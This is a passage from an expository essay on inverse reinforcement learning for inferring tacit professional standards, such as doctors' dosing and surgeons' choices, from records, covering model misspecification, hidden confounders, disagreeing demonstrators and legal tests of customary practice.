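At a discount factor of 0.95, a noisy doctor would keep the patient about 73 per cent of the time under either reward, so the researcher has no reason to prefer the true one. At the doctor's real discount factor, the best action under the rival reward is to send the patient home today. A smaller error in the discount factor can lead to the same wrong recommendation if the rewards are larger. If the doctor's discount factor were 0.949, for example, rewards of −1,899 and 2,000 would have this effect.

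Errors in the dynamics work in a similar way. Earlier, a reward of 10 for success and a reward of 90 for failure both averaged 9, because the high dose succeeded 90 per cent of the time. If it really succeeds 80 per cent of the time, the first reward averages 8 and the second averages 18.

These examples need either large rewards that almost cancel or a reward for failing, and few researchers would find either plausible. If no step could be worth more than 10 points, changing the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.90 would change the total in the first example by at most half a point, too little to reverse the doctor's preference. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their analysis is worst-case, so one bad pair of rewards is enough to rule out a guarantee, and that restricting the possible rewards might help. But the restriction must not exclude the true reward, which is hard to ensure when the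 standard is tacit.

The same paper considers small errors in the observed behaviour, which are unavoidable with limited records. These errors are most dangerous when a doctor is nearly indifferent between doses. A doctor who gives the low dose 50.5 per cent of the time and one who gives it 49.5 per cent of the time have opposite preferences, but their records look almost the same.

### When a nearly correct model is good enough

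Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic, though they also begin with a bad case. If actions can vary continuously, then for any set of demonstrations there could be an expert who behaves very much like the assumed model in every situation but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one. They construct this expert by changing the probabilities of exactly the actions in the demonstrations. Real biases are unlikely to affect exactly those actions.

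Their main result is that, under certain conditions,

average squared error in the reward's parameters ≤ (2/c) × D.

D measures how much the expert's choice probabilities differ from the model's, averaged over the situations the expert faces. The constant c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, it requires that as a parameter rises, an action that has become less likely never becomes more likely again. If the condition holds, more accurate models of people give a stronger guarantee about the reward.

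They also prove that D increases at most in proportion to the error in the discount factor, but this upper bound can be too loose to be useful. With two actions, rewards between −1 and 1, and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.95, the upper bound on D is 40. If the expert chose the low dose 80 per cent of the time and the model predicted 20 per cent, D would be only 0.83.

Their experiments are more reassuring than this limit. On three small grids, simulated people underestimated how often they would slip or cared too little about later rewards. Small departures from the assumed model caused only small errors in the inferred reward. The researchers then had 10 people play Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players did not allow properly for gravity and often crashed before moving far enough sideways, so an algorithm that assumed near-optimal play misjudged where they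 were trying to land. The error fell steadily as the researchers moved the assumed model towards the players' real behaviour.

Hong and colleagues assume that perfect data would identify the reward, and each of their experiments had only one unknown number, such as the position of the landing pad. Skalse and Abate allow almost any reward function, and object that two rewards with very similar parameters can rank policies in opposite order. Both sets of results can be true. A researcher who only needs to find one weight in a well-understood reward can probably tolerate a slightly wrong choice model, but one who wants to discover an unknown standard is much less protected from the model's errors.

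Larger errors in the algorithm's assumptions about how people choose can make its conclusions worse than if it had no data. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with several biases, including optimism, short-sightedness and an exaggerated sense of control. When the algorithm assumed a biased person was only making random mistakes, its conclusions could be worse than its initial guess.

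When the algorithm knew the bias, however, biased people often revealed more about their goals than perfectly rational ones. Every bias tested had this effect at some strength, except one based on loss aversion. In a driving example, a rational driver stays in lane whether or not they like high speeds, because that is the best choice either way. A short-sighted driver who likes speed starts to overtake, which reveals the preference. Chan and colleagues also found evidence that knowing the type of bias, without its exact strength, was better than assuming noise. This matters for professionals because it is much easier to find out that a group of doctors is overoptimistic than to measure by how much.

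### Learning the biases along with the goals

Researchers have built particular biases into IRL, such as aversion to risk and a disproportionate preference for immediate rewards. But choosing the wrong bias can lead to absurd conclusions. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, works through the night and still misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, but an algorithm that assumed a preference for immediate rewards might infer that the student enjoys writing all night.

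Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the planner from data, using a neural network that takes an environment and a reward function and produces a policy. To escape Armstrong and Mindermann's result, they assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. Because this still allows the inverted person, they added one of two further assumptions:

1. The researcher knows the person's goals in some tasks. The network learns how the person plans in those tasks, and the program then uses it to infer the goals in the others.
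2. The person is close to optimal. Training starts from this assumption and lets the network depart from it to fit the behaviour.

In tests on simulated people moving around a grid, some overconfident, some too cautious and some short-sighted, learning the planner could produce better reward estimates than assuming the wrong planner. But the network only approximated planning, and its errors outweighed the benefit of learning the biases, so an exact planner with slightly wrong assumptions about people did better overall.

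This was a limitation of the networks available in 2019, and better ones might change the result. The assumptions will be harder to improve. To use the first assumption in medicine, researchers could ask doctors to pursue a stated goal in a simulator, learn their biases there, and then look for the same biases in hospital records. But Shah and colleagues warn that people probably have different biases in different tasks. Doctors' biases in a simulator may therefore differ from their biases with real patients.

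### Mistaken beliefs that look like strange goals

A professional with ordinary goals may act strangely because they are wrong about the facts. Suppose the dosing doctor believes that the high dose works for 60 per cent of type B patients, when it really works for 90 per cent. If nothing else about the doctor changes, they give type B patients the high dose only 38 per cent of the time, down from 90 per cent.

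A researcher who knows the true success rates and assumes that the doctor does too will fit different weights, 2.24 for safe pressure and −1.03 for each unit of drug. These weights would suggest that the doctor thinks a unit of drug is worth giving only if it raises the chance of safe pressure by at least 46 percentage points, twice the doctor's real threshold. A program trained on this reward would withhold the drug from patients whom the doctor would want to treat if told the true rates.

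The obvious test is to tell the doctor the true success rate. A doctor who was only mistaken should start giving the high dose, and one who really dislikes the drug that much should not. Historical records rarely include such a test, although the publication of a major trial might approximate one.

*Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) represents a decision-maker's goals and beliefs separately. One part of its model turns observations into beliefs about the situation, and the other turns those beliefs into actions. The model allows the person to misunderstand how treatments work and to draw the wrong conclusion from a test result. The person seeks reward but incurs a penalty for departing from their usual way of acting, assumptions about the world or way of reading new evidence. The sizes of these penalties describe how flexible the person is.

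The aim is to describe imperfect behaviour in terms people can understand, not only to reproduce it. But each extra quantity in the model adds another possible explanation for the same action. Jarrett and colleagues deal with this by having the researcher decide which parts to fix and which to learn. A hospital could fix the goal stated in its guidelines and learn what its doctors seem to believe about the drug, or it could fix the beliefs and learn the goals. For the doctor above, either analysis could fit the records, but the two would lead to very different advice.

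Economists have worked on the same problem under the name *dynamic discrete choice*. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a review by Rawat and Rust (2026), shows that the two fields arrived at closely related models with the same formula for choice probabilities. But the fields explain the randomness in choices differently. In the Boltzmann model, a doctor who gives the high dose to 20 per cent of type A patients is making occasional mistakes. In the economists' model, the doctor always makes the best choice but knows something about each patient that the researcher does not.

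The formula fits both explanations equally well, but their practical conclusions are opposite. If the 20 per cent are mistakes, a program that always gives type A patients the low dose would improve on the doctor. If the doctor was responding to something the records leave out, the same program would harm the patients who needed the high dose.

A questionable choice model can still be useful. Rawat and Rust describe a system that used IRL to learn route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. They believe it is the largest published application of IRL. A system can recommend good routes without knowing whether a driver who took a slow road liked the scenery or misjudged the traffic, but we need to know this to describe what drivers value.

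### How expertise and working conditions distort the standard

The dosing example can also show how several familiar features of professional work might affect an inferred standard. In each row of this invented table, the doctor has the same underlying standard of 23 points per unit of drug, and the researcher wrongly assumes the doctor is an ordinary noisy optimiser.

| What the researcher overlooks | Low dose, type A | High dose, type B | Inferred standard, points per unit |
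|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 90% | 23 |
| Fast recognition makes choices very consistent | 98% | 98% | 25 |
| Fear of blame adds 1 point to the high dose | 60% | 96% | 17 |
| Fatigue halves β for type B patients | 80% | 75% | 26 |
| A budget charge costs the doctor 0.5 points per unit | 92% | 77% | 28 |

An experienced doctor may recognise a type A patient at once and give the low dose without considering the high one. The algorithm still treats the high dose as an option that the doctor weighed and rejected. As a result, both inferred weights more than double, though the threshold barely changes, and the doctor seems to care far more about each difference than they do. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues showing that mistakes about which options a person considered can be catastrophic for the inference.

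Defensive practice, in which doctors treat patients partly to avoid complaints or lawsuits, makes the drug look more worthwhile than the doctor thinks it is. Researchers should not automatically remove this effect, because although fear of lawsuits probably distorts the standard, fear of respected colleagues' judgment may be how the profession enforces it.

Fatigue does little harm if it makes all choices equally noisy, because the Boltzmann model allows for that kind of error. In the table, it affects only decisions about type B patients, perhaps because they tend to arrive at night, so the doctor appears more reluctant to use the drug. Tired doctors may also fall back on whatever is easiest, which is a consistent bias rather than noise.

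Financial incentives can shift the result in either direction. The budget charge makes the doctor look more cautious, but a payment of 0.5 points per unit would make them look less cautious. That payment would produce exactly the same records as the fear of blame in the table, so a researcher could not determine which was responsible by observing more patients of these types.

Researchers can sometimes separate these influences by finding a change in only one of them. They could compare the same doctors' decisions at the beginning and end of a shift, or before and after a new payment scheme. If the inferred standard changes when only the payment has changed, part of it was probably a response to payment. This assumes that the doctors' actual standard stayed the same. That is a safer assumption over one shift than over several years, because doctors may eventually come to regard what they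 were paid to do as good practice.

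## What if the professional saw something the record leaves out?

A doctor who seems inconsistent may be responding to something that nobody recorded. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues give an example in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Treatment A is best for the 25 per cent of patients who have low blood pressure, and treatment B is best for everyone else. The doctors always choose correctly, but the dataset doesn't include blood pressure. Ordinary IRL might conclude that B is the better treatment and that a quarter of the decisions are mistakes.

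Maximum entropy IRL would fit this dataset by giving treatment B a reward ln 3 (about 1.10) points higher than treatment A's, because the doctors chose B three times as often. That reward predicts treatment A for a quarter of patients, and so does the true explanation if nobody can tell which patients had low blood pressure. If the records contain one decision per patient and nothing else that depends on blood pressure, data from a million more patients would not help distinguish the two explanations.

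As with the dosing doctor, the right advice depends on which explanation is true. Suppose the right treatment works for 90 per cent of patients and the wrong one for 30 per cent. The table gives the share of patients who would recover.

| | Doctors were responding to blood pressure | Doctors who chose A were mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| The doctors | 90% | 75% |
| A program that always gives B | 75% | 90% |
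| A program that gives A to a random quarter of patients | 67.5% | 75% |

Judging from the dataset, the last program appears to copy the doctors perfectly. But if the doctors based their choices on blood pressure, the program does worse than the one that ignores a quarter of what they did.

### The smallest adjustment that excuses the experts

Benac and colleagues point out that the choice between these explanations depends on whether we have more trust in the data collection or in the doctors. They trust the doctors, and ask how much information would have to be missing for the doctors' choices to be near-optimal. Their method, minimum-perturbation IRL, works as follows:

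1. Fit an ordinary reward function to the recorded measurements and treatments.
2. Freeze it, so that later steps cannot change it.
3. Give each patient's stay its own adjustments. Each one is a bonus or penalty for one treatment when the measurements are near a certain point, and it fades as they move away from that point.
4. Find the smallest adjustments that make the treatments in that stay look near-optimal.
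5. Average the size of the adjustments over all stays.

In symbols, the reward for action a in situation x during stay n is

r̄(x,a) + Σₖ κ(x,μₖ)zₙₖₐ,

where r̄ is the frozen reward, the μₖ are the points, κ measures how close x is to each point, and the z's are the adjustments. The size for a stay is the sum of the z's, ignoring their signs. One hidden fact can affect many decisions about the same patient, so the method counts each adjustment once per stay.

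Because the form of κ is fixed, the size of the adjustments can indicate how much information is missing. If the program could also choose how strongly the reward responds to z, it could halve every adjustment and double the response, and half as much information would seem to be missing.

In the blood-pressure example, suppose the program has to make every recorded choice 90 per cent likely. The treatment each patient received then needs a lead of ln 9, or 2.20 points. B already leads by 1.10, so patients who received B need an adjustment of 1.10 and patients who received A need 3.30. The average adjustment across all patients is 1.65, and it would be the same if the doctors who chose A had made mistakes.

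Benac and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of task. In the first, an agent walks to the middle of a square and turns left or right depending on a fact hidden from the program. Two versions add a second turn. The second task simulates 30 monthly decisions about chemotherapy for a brain tumour. The third uses 1,684 real intensive-care stays by patients with hypotension, from MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the Boston database. The table gives the percentage of actions matched. For the first task, this counts only actions taken where the paths divide.

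| Task and available information | Ordinary IRL | With adjustments | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| One turn, one hidden fact | 67.9 | 99.6 | 1.2 |
| Two turns, one hidden fact | 59.6 | 98.4 | 1.1 |
| Two turns, two hidden facts | 59.4 | 97.1 | 2.7 |
| Cancer: all but one measurement | 93.7 | 97.7 | 0.54 |
| Cancer: time and two measurements | 91.7 | 97.2 | 0.91 |
| Cancer: time only | 87.9 | 96.3 | 1.65 |
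| Hypotension: time and 14 measurements | 63.2 | 89.4 | 5.63 |
| Hypotension: time and weak predictors | 55.2 | 90.7 | 13.56 |
| Hypotension: time only | 54.8 | 90.2 | 13.66 |

The simulations support using the size of the adjustment as a measure of missing information. One hidden fact required about the same adjustment whether it controlled one turn or two, and two independent facts required more than twice as much. In the hospital records, adding measurements that predict little hardly changed the size, but adding all 14 measurements reduced it by 59 per cent. However, the simulated demonstrators were experts with extra information, so these tests don't show how the method handles plain mistakes.

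### What the 89 per cent means

The researchers fitted each stay's adjustments to the treatments given during that stay, then counted how many of those same treatments the model matched. The rise from 63.2 to 89.4 per cent therefore does not mean that the method became better at predicting what doctors do. They describe no test on patients held back from training. With 30 points and four possible treatments, each stay had 120 adjustable numbers for about 60 hourly decisions, although the penalty on the numbers' size pushes many of them towards zero.

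The model even matched slightly more treatments with only the time as input than with all the measurements. The match rate is therefore very weak evidence of how well the model represents the doctors' reasons. For a new patient, the model would have no treatments to fit its adjustments to, so its predictions would probably be about as accurate as those of ordinary IRL.

The size of the adjustments is more informative. If the doctors were near-optimal, they were using a lot of information that the 14 measurements don't contain. It is hard to say how much, because the size has no natural unit and depends on settings such as how random the model assumes choices to be. Sizes also can't be compared between tasks, and the researchers report no margins of error.

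The method can suggest where to look for the missing information, but it cannot recover it. In the cancer simulator, when time was the only information available, ordinary IRL did badly around months 3, 9 and 22, and the largest adjustments were near those months. A researcher who got a similar result from hospital data would know which decisions to ask the doctors about.

Freezing the first reward also preserves its errors. In the blood-pressure example, it would still rate B above A for every patient, and the adjustments would only mark the exceptions. The errors can be worse when a hidden cue is correlated with something in the record. Suppose doctors give lower doses to patients who look frail, and the record includes age but not appearance. Ordinary IRL may produce a reward that attributes the lower doses to age, and nothing in the later steps would correct it.

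### Checking whether the experts knew more

Richer records can sometimes test the assumption that the experts had good reasons. If doctors gave treatment A in the morning because the patient's blood pressure was low, and it stays low all day, they will almost certainly give A again in the afternoon. If the morning choice was a random slip, the chance of a second A is only 25 per cent. A doctor with a habit of giving A would also repeat it, so the most useful cases are those in which different doctors treated the same patient.

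Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025) systematically use such histories in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*. They distinguish facts that only the expert could see from disturbances that neither the expert nor the program could see. Earlier situations and actions contain traces of what the expert saw, so a policy that uses the history can act on some of that information, according to *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026). The disturbances create false associations between situations and actions. Shao and colleagues remove these associations with instrumental variable regression, which here relies on the variation that the history can predict. Their algorithm did better than earlier causal methods on simulated control tasks, including robot control.

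Outcomes can also help, but a doctor's choice of treatment affects the outcome as well as reflecting what the doctor knew. If 90 per cent of patients recover after either treatment, the doctors may be choosing the best treatment for each patient, or the treatments may be equally good for everyone. A judgment is easier to test when it doesn't change what is being judged.

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) tests whether emergency doctors use relevant information beyond the nine inputs to a standard risk score when they admit or discharge patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. A decision counts as accurate if it matches whether the patient, in hindsight, should have been in hospital. The test pairs patients with nearly identical values on the nine inputs, then randomly swaps the doctors' decisions within pairs. If the doctors knew nothing relevant beyond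 those inputs, the swapped decisions should be about as accurate as the real ones.

The real decisions were more accurate than chance could plausibly explain, so the doctors were using information that the score lacked. Yet the score was arguably more accurate than the doctors overall. A program can be more accurate than an expert who has valuable extra information, if the expert uses the rest badly. The test doesn't show what the doctors' extra information was. Some of it may have been elsewhere in the hospital's records, since the comparison used only nine inputs.

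### When hidden information makes learning impossible

Some omissions are harmless. If a doctor picks whichever of two equivalent drugs is closer, a program can pick at random and do just as well. The harmful omissions are *hidden confounders*, unrecorded factors that influence both the action and the result, as blood pressure does in the example.

Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, give the example of drones that film motorway traffic from above and record the cars' positions and speeds, but not the tail lights that drivers react to. In a simplified version where every quantity is 0 or 1, the driver always earns the full reward of 1. A program that reproduces the driver's choices exactly, given what the drone recorded, averages 0.5.

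They prove when copying is guaranteed to work, given a diagram of what influences what but no further knowledge of the probabilities. The recorded variables must include a set that, once known, leaves no connection between the action and the result except the action's own effect. The program should then copy the expert's choices using only that set. Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim (2022), in *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, extend the condition to sequences of decisions.

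Recording more does not always help. In one of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the camera also captured whether a car on the left was braking. That car responded to the tail light, but also to the weather, which affected the reward. A program that used the braking therefore varied its speed with the weather, although the human driver had not. The gap between its results and the driver's was 0.29, compared with 0.002 for a program that ignored the braking. Similarly, the method in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) gives a simulated robot in a maze its position, joint angles and velocities, but not its compass.

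When no suitable set exists, a program can sometimes use a recorded intermediate result instead. For example, if a treatment affected survival only through a measured change in the patient, the program could try to produce the same pattern of changes as the expert did. This works only if the records show how the treatment affects that measurement, and they often don't.

Inferring a reward does not avoid the problem. *Causal Imitation Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a driver who responds to car horns that the drone recording the traffic doesn't pick up. The driver always does the right thing, so the average reward is 1 for every recorded combination of traffic and action. A constant reward fits this perfectly, and in the paper's example ordinary IRL learns a policy that earns 0.5.

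More records of the same kind would not fix this. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that when important factors are hidden, a different environment can produce the same records but respond differently to a newcomer's actions. In one of its examples, the average reward in the records is 0.1, but someone who took the same actions without the original agent's hidden reasons would average 0.5.

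Ruan and colleagues show how to adapt IRL when the causal diagram permits it. Their method first selects recorded variables that satisfy either a stricter version of the condition for copying or another condition that allows a policy's effects to be calculated. It then searches for a policy that does well under every reward consistent with the diagram and the records. If it finds one, that policy performs at least as well as the expert, and can do better if the researcher knows something about the form of the reward. In a simulation based on real motorway data, this method performed best, while ordinary IRL and plain copying failed to match the driver.

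This guarantee, like the one for Abbeel and Ng's feature matching, covers how well the program performs, not whether it has found the expert's standard. It also holds only if the diagram is right. *Causal Imitation for Markov Decision Processes*, a follow-up by Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, starts from the problem that researchers may not know the causal structure.

Another possibility is to find *proxies*, recorded variables that reflect the hidden factor. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (2025) proves that when an unrecorded context affects both the dynamics and the reward, observational data alone do not determine the expected reward. Suitable proxies can make the expected reward calculable, provided they respond differently enough to different contexts. For instance, how often nurses check on a patient might be a proxy for how worried the staff are, but someone would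 have to show that it tracks their worry closely enough.

### Rewards that depend on the patient

Sometimes the record contains the relevant fact and the reward function ignores it. Contextual IRL addresses this by letting the reward depend on facts that stay fixed during treatment, such as age. Belogolovsky, Korsunsky and colleagues (2019), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs*, write it as

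R(s) = f(c)·φ(s),

where φ(s) is the list of features of situation s, c is the context, and f(c) gives the weights for that context. In their driving simulator, an ambulance cares mostly about speed and may leave the road, while a bus puts safety first. Instead of learning a separate reward for each vehicle, the program learns the function f, which can then supply weights for a vehicle it has never seen. If the blood-pressure dataset had included each patient's pressure, f could have favoured A when it was low and B otherwise.

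They tested this on the records of 14,591 patients with sepsis. The context was seven facts, including age, weight, other illnesses and whether the patient was on a ventilator at the start. For patients held back from training, the method matched 83.7 per cent of vasopressor decisions when f was a neural network and 45.2 per cent when f was linear, compared with 73.1 per cent for copying.

Belogolovsky and colleagues take this as a sign that doctors adapt treatment to the patient. Doctors surely do, but the experiment is weak evidence of it, because the copying program received the same seven facts. Belogolovsky and colleagues also didn't include a version of their method without those facts in the comparison. They instead compare their result with the roughly 80 per cent that an earlier study reached on similar data.

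They also chose how to group measurements into situations partly by how consistent the grouping made the doctors look, preferring groupings in which a patient rarely received different treatments in the same situation. This is a sensible way to build a model, but it can hide inconsistencies that might reveal missing information. The network also produces 5,005 weights for each patient, which makes the result hard to read as a standard.

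### Cues that nobody writes down

Missing information is probably a greater problem for tacit standards than for explicit ones. Alur and colleagues mention doctors' conversations with patients and sports scouts' impressions of players as information that is hard to put in a table. Whoever designs a record can include only what they think of and know how to describe, so the record tends to leave out the particulars that Polanyi thought skilled people could not list.

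Suppose a financial adviser asks for an extra document whenever a client sounds evasive. The files show that the adviser asked some clients for it but not others with identical paperwork. IRL might treat the difference as noise. Or, if new clients tend to sound more evasive, it might infer a reward for asking new clients for the document. A program trained on that reward would ask every new client for it, and the adviser's colleagues would probably object.

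Researchers can draw a causal diagram without naming the cue by including an unknown factor that affects both the adviser's decision and its result. But copying the adviser is not guaranteed to work when such a factor exists, so the diagram would help them recognize the problem but not solve it.

Audio or video might capture the missing cue, but as the braking car example shows, researchers need to consider what each new variable responds to. Researchers could also show professionals two cases that look the same in the record but led to different decisions, and ask what the difference was. Someone who can't explain it might still be able to point to the moment in a recording when they decided.

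Researchers can also have professionals judge written cases, so that they have only the information the program has. This removes the hidden confounder, but the researchers may learn only how doctors decide when they can't see the patient.

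## Whose conduct sets the standard when professionals differ?

Suppose 100 surgeons each see the same number of patients with the same condition. Sixty always operate and 40 never do. A maximum entropy model fitted to their combined records treats them as the work of one inconsistent surgeon. Operations outnumber decisions not to operate by 3 to 2, so the model assigns operating a reward that is ln 1.5, or about 0.41, higher than the reward for not operating.

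None of the surgeons has this slight preference. The model gets the overall share of operations right, but it predicts that a surgeon will treat two successive patients differently 48 per cent of the time, which never happens. The preference it infers also depends on how many patients each surgeon sees. If each of the 40 saw twice as many patients as each of the 60, the model would infer a slight preference for not operating, even though no surgeon's preference had changed.

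The two groups may disagree about how much risk is worth taking, which is a disagreement about the standard itself. Or they may share a standard but choose differently because their skills differ. A surgeon who performs an operation well has more reason to perform it. One group may also be making a systematic error, or its patients may differ in a way the records omit. A researcher has to decide which explanation is likely before choosing a method, because each method assumes one.

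### Estimating each demonstrator's skill

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2024) assumes that there is one true reward and that each person perceives it imperfectly. In its method, IRLEED, demonstrator i acts on the reward r + bᵢ, where r is the true reward and bᵢ is a personal bias. The parameter βᵢ measures how consistently the person chooses what seems best to them.

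The algorithm estimates all of these together. It adjusts each person's bias until the model reproduces that person's behaviour. It also adjusts the shared reward towards matching everyone's average behaviour, giving more weight to more consistent people.

Beliaev and Pedarsani prove that when all demonstrators supply the same amount of data, ordinary feature matching produces a policy that earns exactly their mean reward. To see whether IRLEED could do better, they tested it on Lunar Lander with three simulated demonstrators at a time. The table shows each method's score when it learned only from fixed records, as a hospital program would have to. A score of 1 matches the best demonstrator.

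| Demonstrators | Pooling everyone | IRLEED |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent and biased | 0.81 | 1.34 |
| Inconsistent only | 1.05 | 1.18 |
| Biased only | 0.99 | 1.14 |
| Neither | 0.99 | 0.98 |

IRLEED can outperform everyone it learned from. But the researchers gave each demonstrator a bias at random, independently of the others, so the errors tended to cancel out. Doctors who trained at the same medical school may share a bias, and the algorithm would count that bias as part of the true reward.

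The data also don't determine how to divide a person's reward into a shared part and a personal part. The algorithm could set the shared reward to zero and attribute everything to bias. Beliaev and Pedarsani penalise squared biases to prevent this, but for the surgeons this would bring back the original problem. Suppose the 60 prefer operating by 4 points and the 40 prefer not operating by 4 points. If everyone is equally consistent, the sum of the squared biases is smallest when the shared reward is the mean, 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 4 = 0.8. The method would again infer a mild preference for operating and treat all 100 surgeons as biased.

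Beliaev and Pedarsani offer no guarantee that IRLEED finds a better reward than pooling does. They checked the recovered reward only in a small grid, where it was closer to the true reward than the pooled estimate was.

### Allowing more than one reward

Beliaev and Pedarsani note that another line of research assumes all the demonstrators are optimal even though they behave differently. A researcher who accepts this can fit several rewards, usually by guessing which people belong together, fitting a reward to each group, reassigning each person to the group whose reward best explains their choices, and repeating until the groups stop changing.

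This would work well for the surgeons. If one reward leads to operating 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent, three operations in a row are 729 times as likely under the first. However, the records must identify the surgeon, and somebody has to decide how many groups to allow. With 100 groups, every surgeon would have their own standard, and no departure from it could count as a mistake. Even with the right two groups, the algorithm could not determine which group's standard to follow.

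*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* keeps the idea of a single right reward but doesn't require anyone to be following it closely. The researcher declares a limit, εₖ, on how far demonstrator k falls short of the best possible total. A reward function r remains possible only if

V*(r) − Vₖ(r) ≤ εₖ for every demonstrator k,

where Vₖ(r) is the total that demonstrator k would expect under r and V*(r) is the highest total anyone could expect. Each new demonstrator can rule out rewards but can never bring one back.

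The paper proves that the remaining rewards are nearly right if some mixture of the demonstrators is nearly optimal and their declared limits are small. The remaining rewards can also be nearly right when every demonstrator is poor, provided that each badly wrong reward conflicts with at least one demonstrator's limit. Both results assume that the limits never exclude the true reward.

In one test, simulated demonstrators crossed a grid with 20 portals, and each knew how to use only one. The researchers measured how far the truly best policy fell short of the optimum under the learned reward, so 0 is ideal. The shortfall was 0.389 with one demonstrator and 0.043 with 20. With a maximum entropy method, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550, because the method kept rewarding what most demonstrators did. In a second test, five demonstrators each knew one of five arithmetic tools. A language model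 trained on all five demonstrators ranked a fully correct answer above a nearly correct one 75 per cent of the time, up from 64 per cent with one demonstrator.

These demonstrators each knew part of the same right answer, whereas the surgeons give conflicting answers. If the researcher declares all 100 surgeons perfect, the only possible reward assigns equal value to operating and not operating. If the researcher declares the 40 perfect and allows the 60 to be up to 5 points short, operating must be between 0 and 5 points worse than not operating. If the researcher swaps these limits, not operating must be between 0 and 5 points worse. Group size doesn't affect the result, which avoids the problem with pooling, but the researcher must decide whom to trust before starting. When the limits are unknown, the paper suggests tuning them by checking how well the results perform, which requires some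 other measure of good work.

### Removing the outliers

Bovenzi and colleagues let the majority decide whom to trust. Using records from the Boston hospital, they studied 4,488 patients with hypotension and 6,224 with sepsis in three steps:

1. They fitted a maximum entropy reward to all the patients' stays.
2. They compared each treatment with the one this reward rated highest and gave each stay the score exp(−average shortfall). They then removed the half with the lowest scores.
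3. They fitted a second reward to the stays that remained.

They removed whole stays rather than single decisions because they expected a stay with a few recognisable mistakes to contain others that the first reward had missed. The shortfall is based only on the patient's expected condition at the next step, so a treatment whose benefit comes later can look like a mistake.

The procedure can also turn a narrow majority into unanimity. With the 100 surgeons, the first reward slightly favours operating, so the 40 who never operate get the lowest scores. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the records would remove all of theirs and some from the other group. Only surgeons who operate would remain, so the second reward would strongly favour operating.

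For hypotension, most of the situations whose rewards changed became more valuable, while for sepsis the changes were larger but went in both directions. Bovenzi and colleagues suggest that sepsis has clearer treatment guidelines, while many intensive care units have no protocol for hypotension and so leave more to the clinician's judgement.

They also compared how much patients in different groups would gain from the consensus treatment. For hypotension, Black patients would gain more than White patients, patients on Medicaid (US public insurance for people with low incomes) more than those on Medicare (mainly for older people), and single patients more than married ones. The differences were 0.0098, 0.0111 and 0.0138 points, on a scale where the reward for a situation runs from −1 to 1. They found no significant differences for sepsis. In the paper's introduction, they report the group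 differences for sepsis, but in its results and discussion they report them for hypotension.

These differences could still indicate unequal care, though they are small and Bovenzi and colleagues acknowledge that age may explain some of them. But "gain" here means a higher score on a reward inferred from the consensus, so the comparison shows whose treatment was furthest from the consensus. That treatment was also the worst only if the consensus was right.

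There is little independent evidence that care in the removed stays was worse. Patients in those stays were no more likely than other patients to die in hospital, for either disease. Bovenzi and colleagues reply, correctly, that death is a crude measure of care, but they have no better one. They did find that stays with low scores tended to end in situations with lower rewards, but those rewards came from the same inference.

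A clinician who departs far from the consensus may be better than those who follow it. The first doctors to adopt an improved treatment will look the same as doctors who have fallen behind, and the procedure would remove both groups' data. Bovenzi and colleagues concede that clinicians may have no clear consensus and that a poor first reward could cause the method to remove relevant data. Their method seems more useful for choosing which cases a panel of clinicians should review than for deciding which cases were handled wrongly.

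Removing outliers also cannot correct a bias that most clinicians share. In *Identifying Differential Patient Care Through Inverse Intent Inference*, Jeong, Nayak and colleagues (2024) propose looking for such biases by comparing groups of patients. For example, a program would learn how doctors treat men with sepsis, then predict how those doctors would have treated each woman if they had followed the same approach. A difference between the prediction and her actual treatment might reveal unequal care.

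The evidence so far is preliminary. Jeong and colleagues trained a program to copy doctors' doses, and it distinguished between dose categories fairly well (AUC of 0.83). Their plots suggest that women generally received less vasopressor than men, and that fluid and vasopressor treatment differed by race. But they have not yet compared predicted with actual treatment or reported results from IRL, leaving both to future work. The plots alone cannot show whether doctors had different goals for men and women or were treating patients with different needs.

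### Custom and negligence in court

Courts have to decide how far common practice determines what a professional should have done. In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges up the American east coast when a gale sank one barge from each tow. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, which would have let its crew hear a storm warning in time to seek shelter. In *The T.J. Hooper*, Judge Learned Hand (1932) upheld the finding that the tugs were unseaworthy.

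In his Second Circuit opinion, Hand accepted that prudent conduct is usually common conduct, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. He added that courts "must in the end say what is required" because some precautions are so important that even universal neglect does not excuse omitting them. An IRL program trained on a fleet without radios would instead have inferred that storm warnings were not worth the cost of a receiver.

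English law has given doctors more protection. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a psychiatric patient suffered fractures during a seizure caused by electroconvulsive therapy. His doctor had neither given him a relaxant drug nor had staff hold him down. According to MDDUS's *A responsible body of medical men*, the expert witnesses differed markedly in their own practice, and one called the lack of restraint "foolhardy". Mr Justice McNair told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper. The jury found for the hospital.

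Under this test, both groups of surgeons could be acting properly. The test doesn't average their practices or require the minority to join the majority. In this respect it resembles fitting several reward functions, except that somebody still has to judge whether each group is "responsible".

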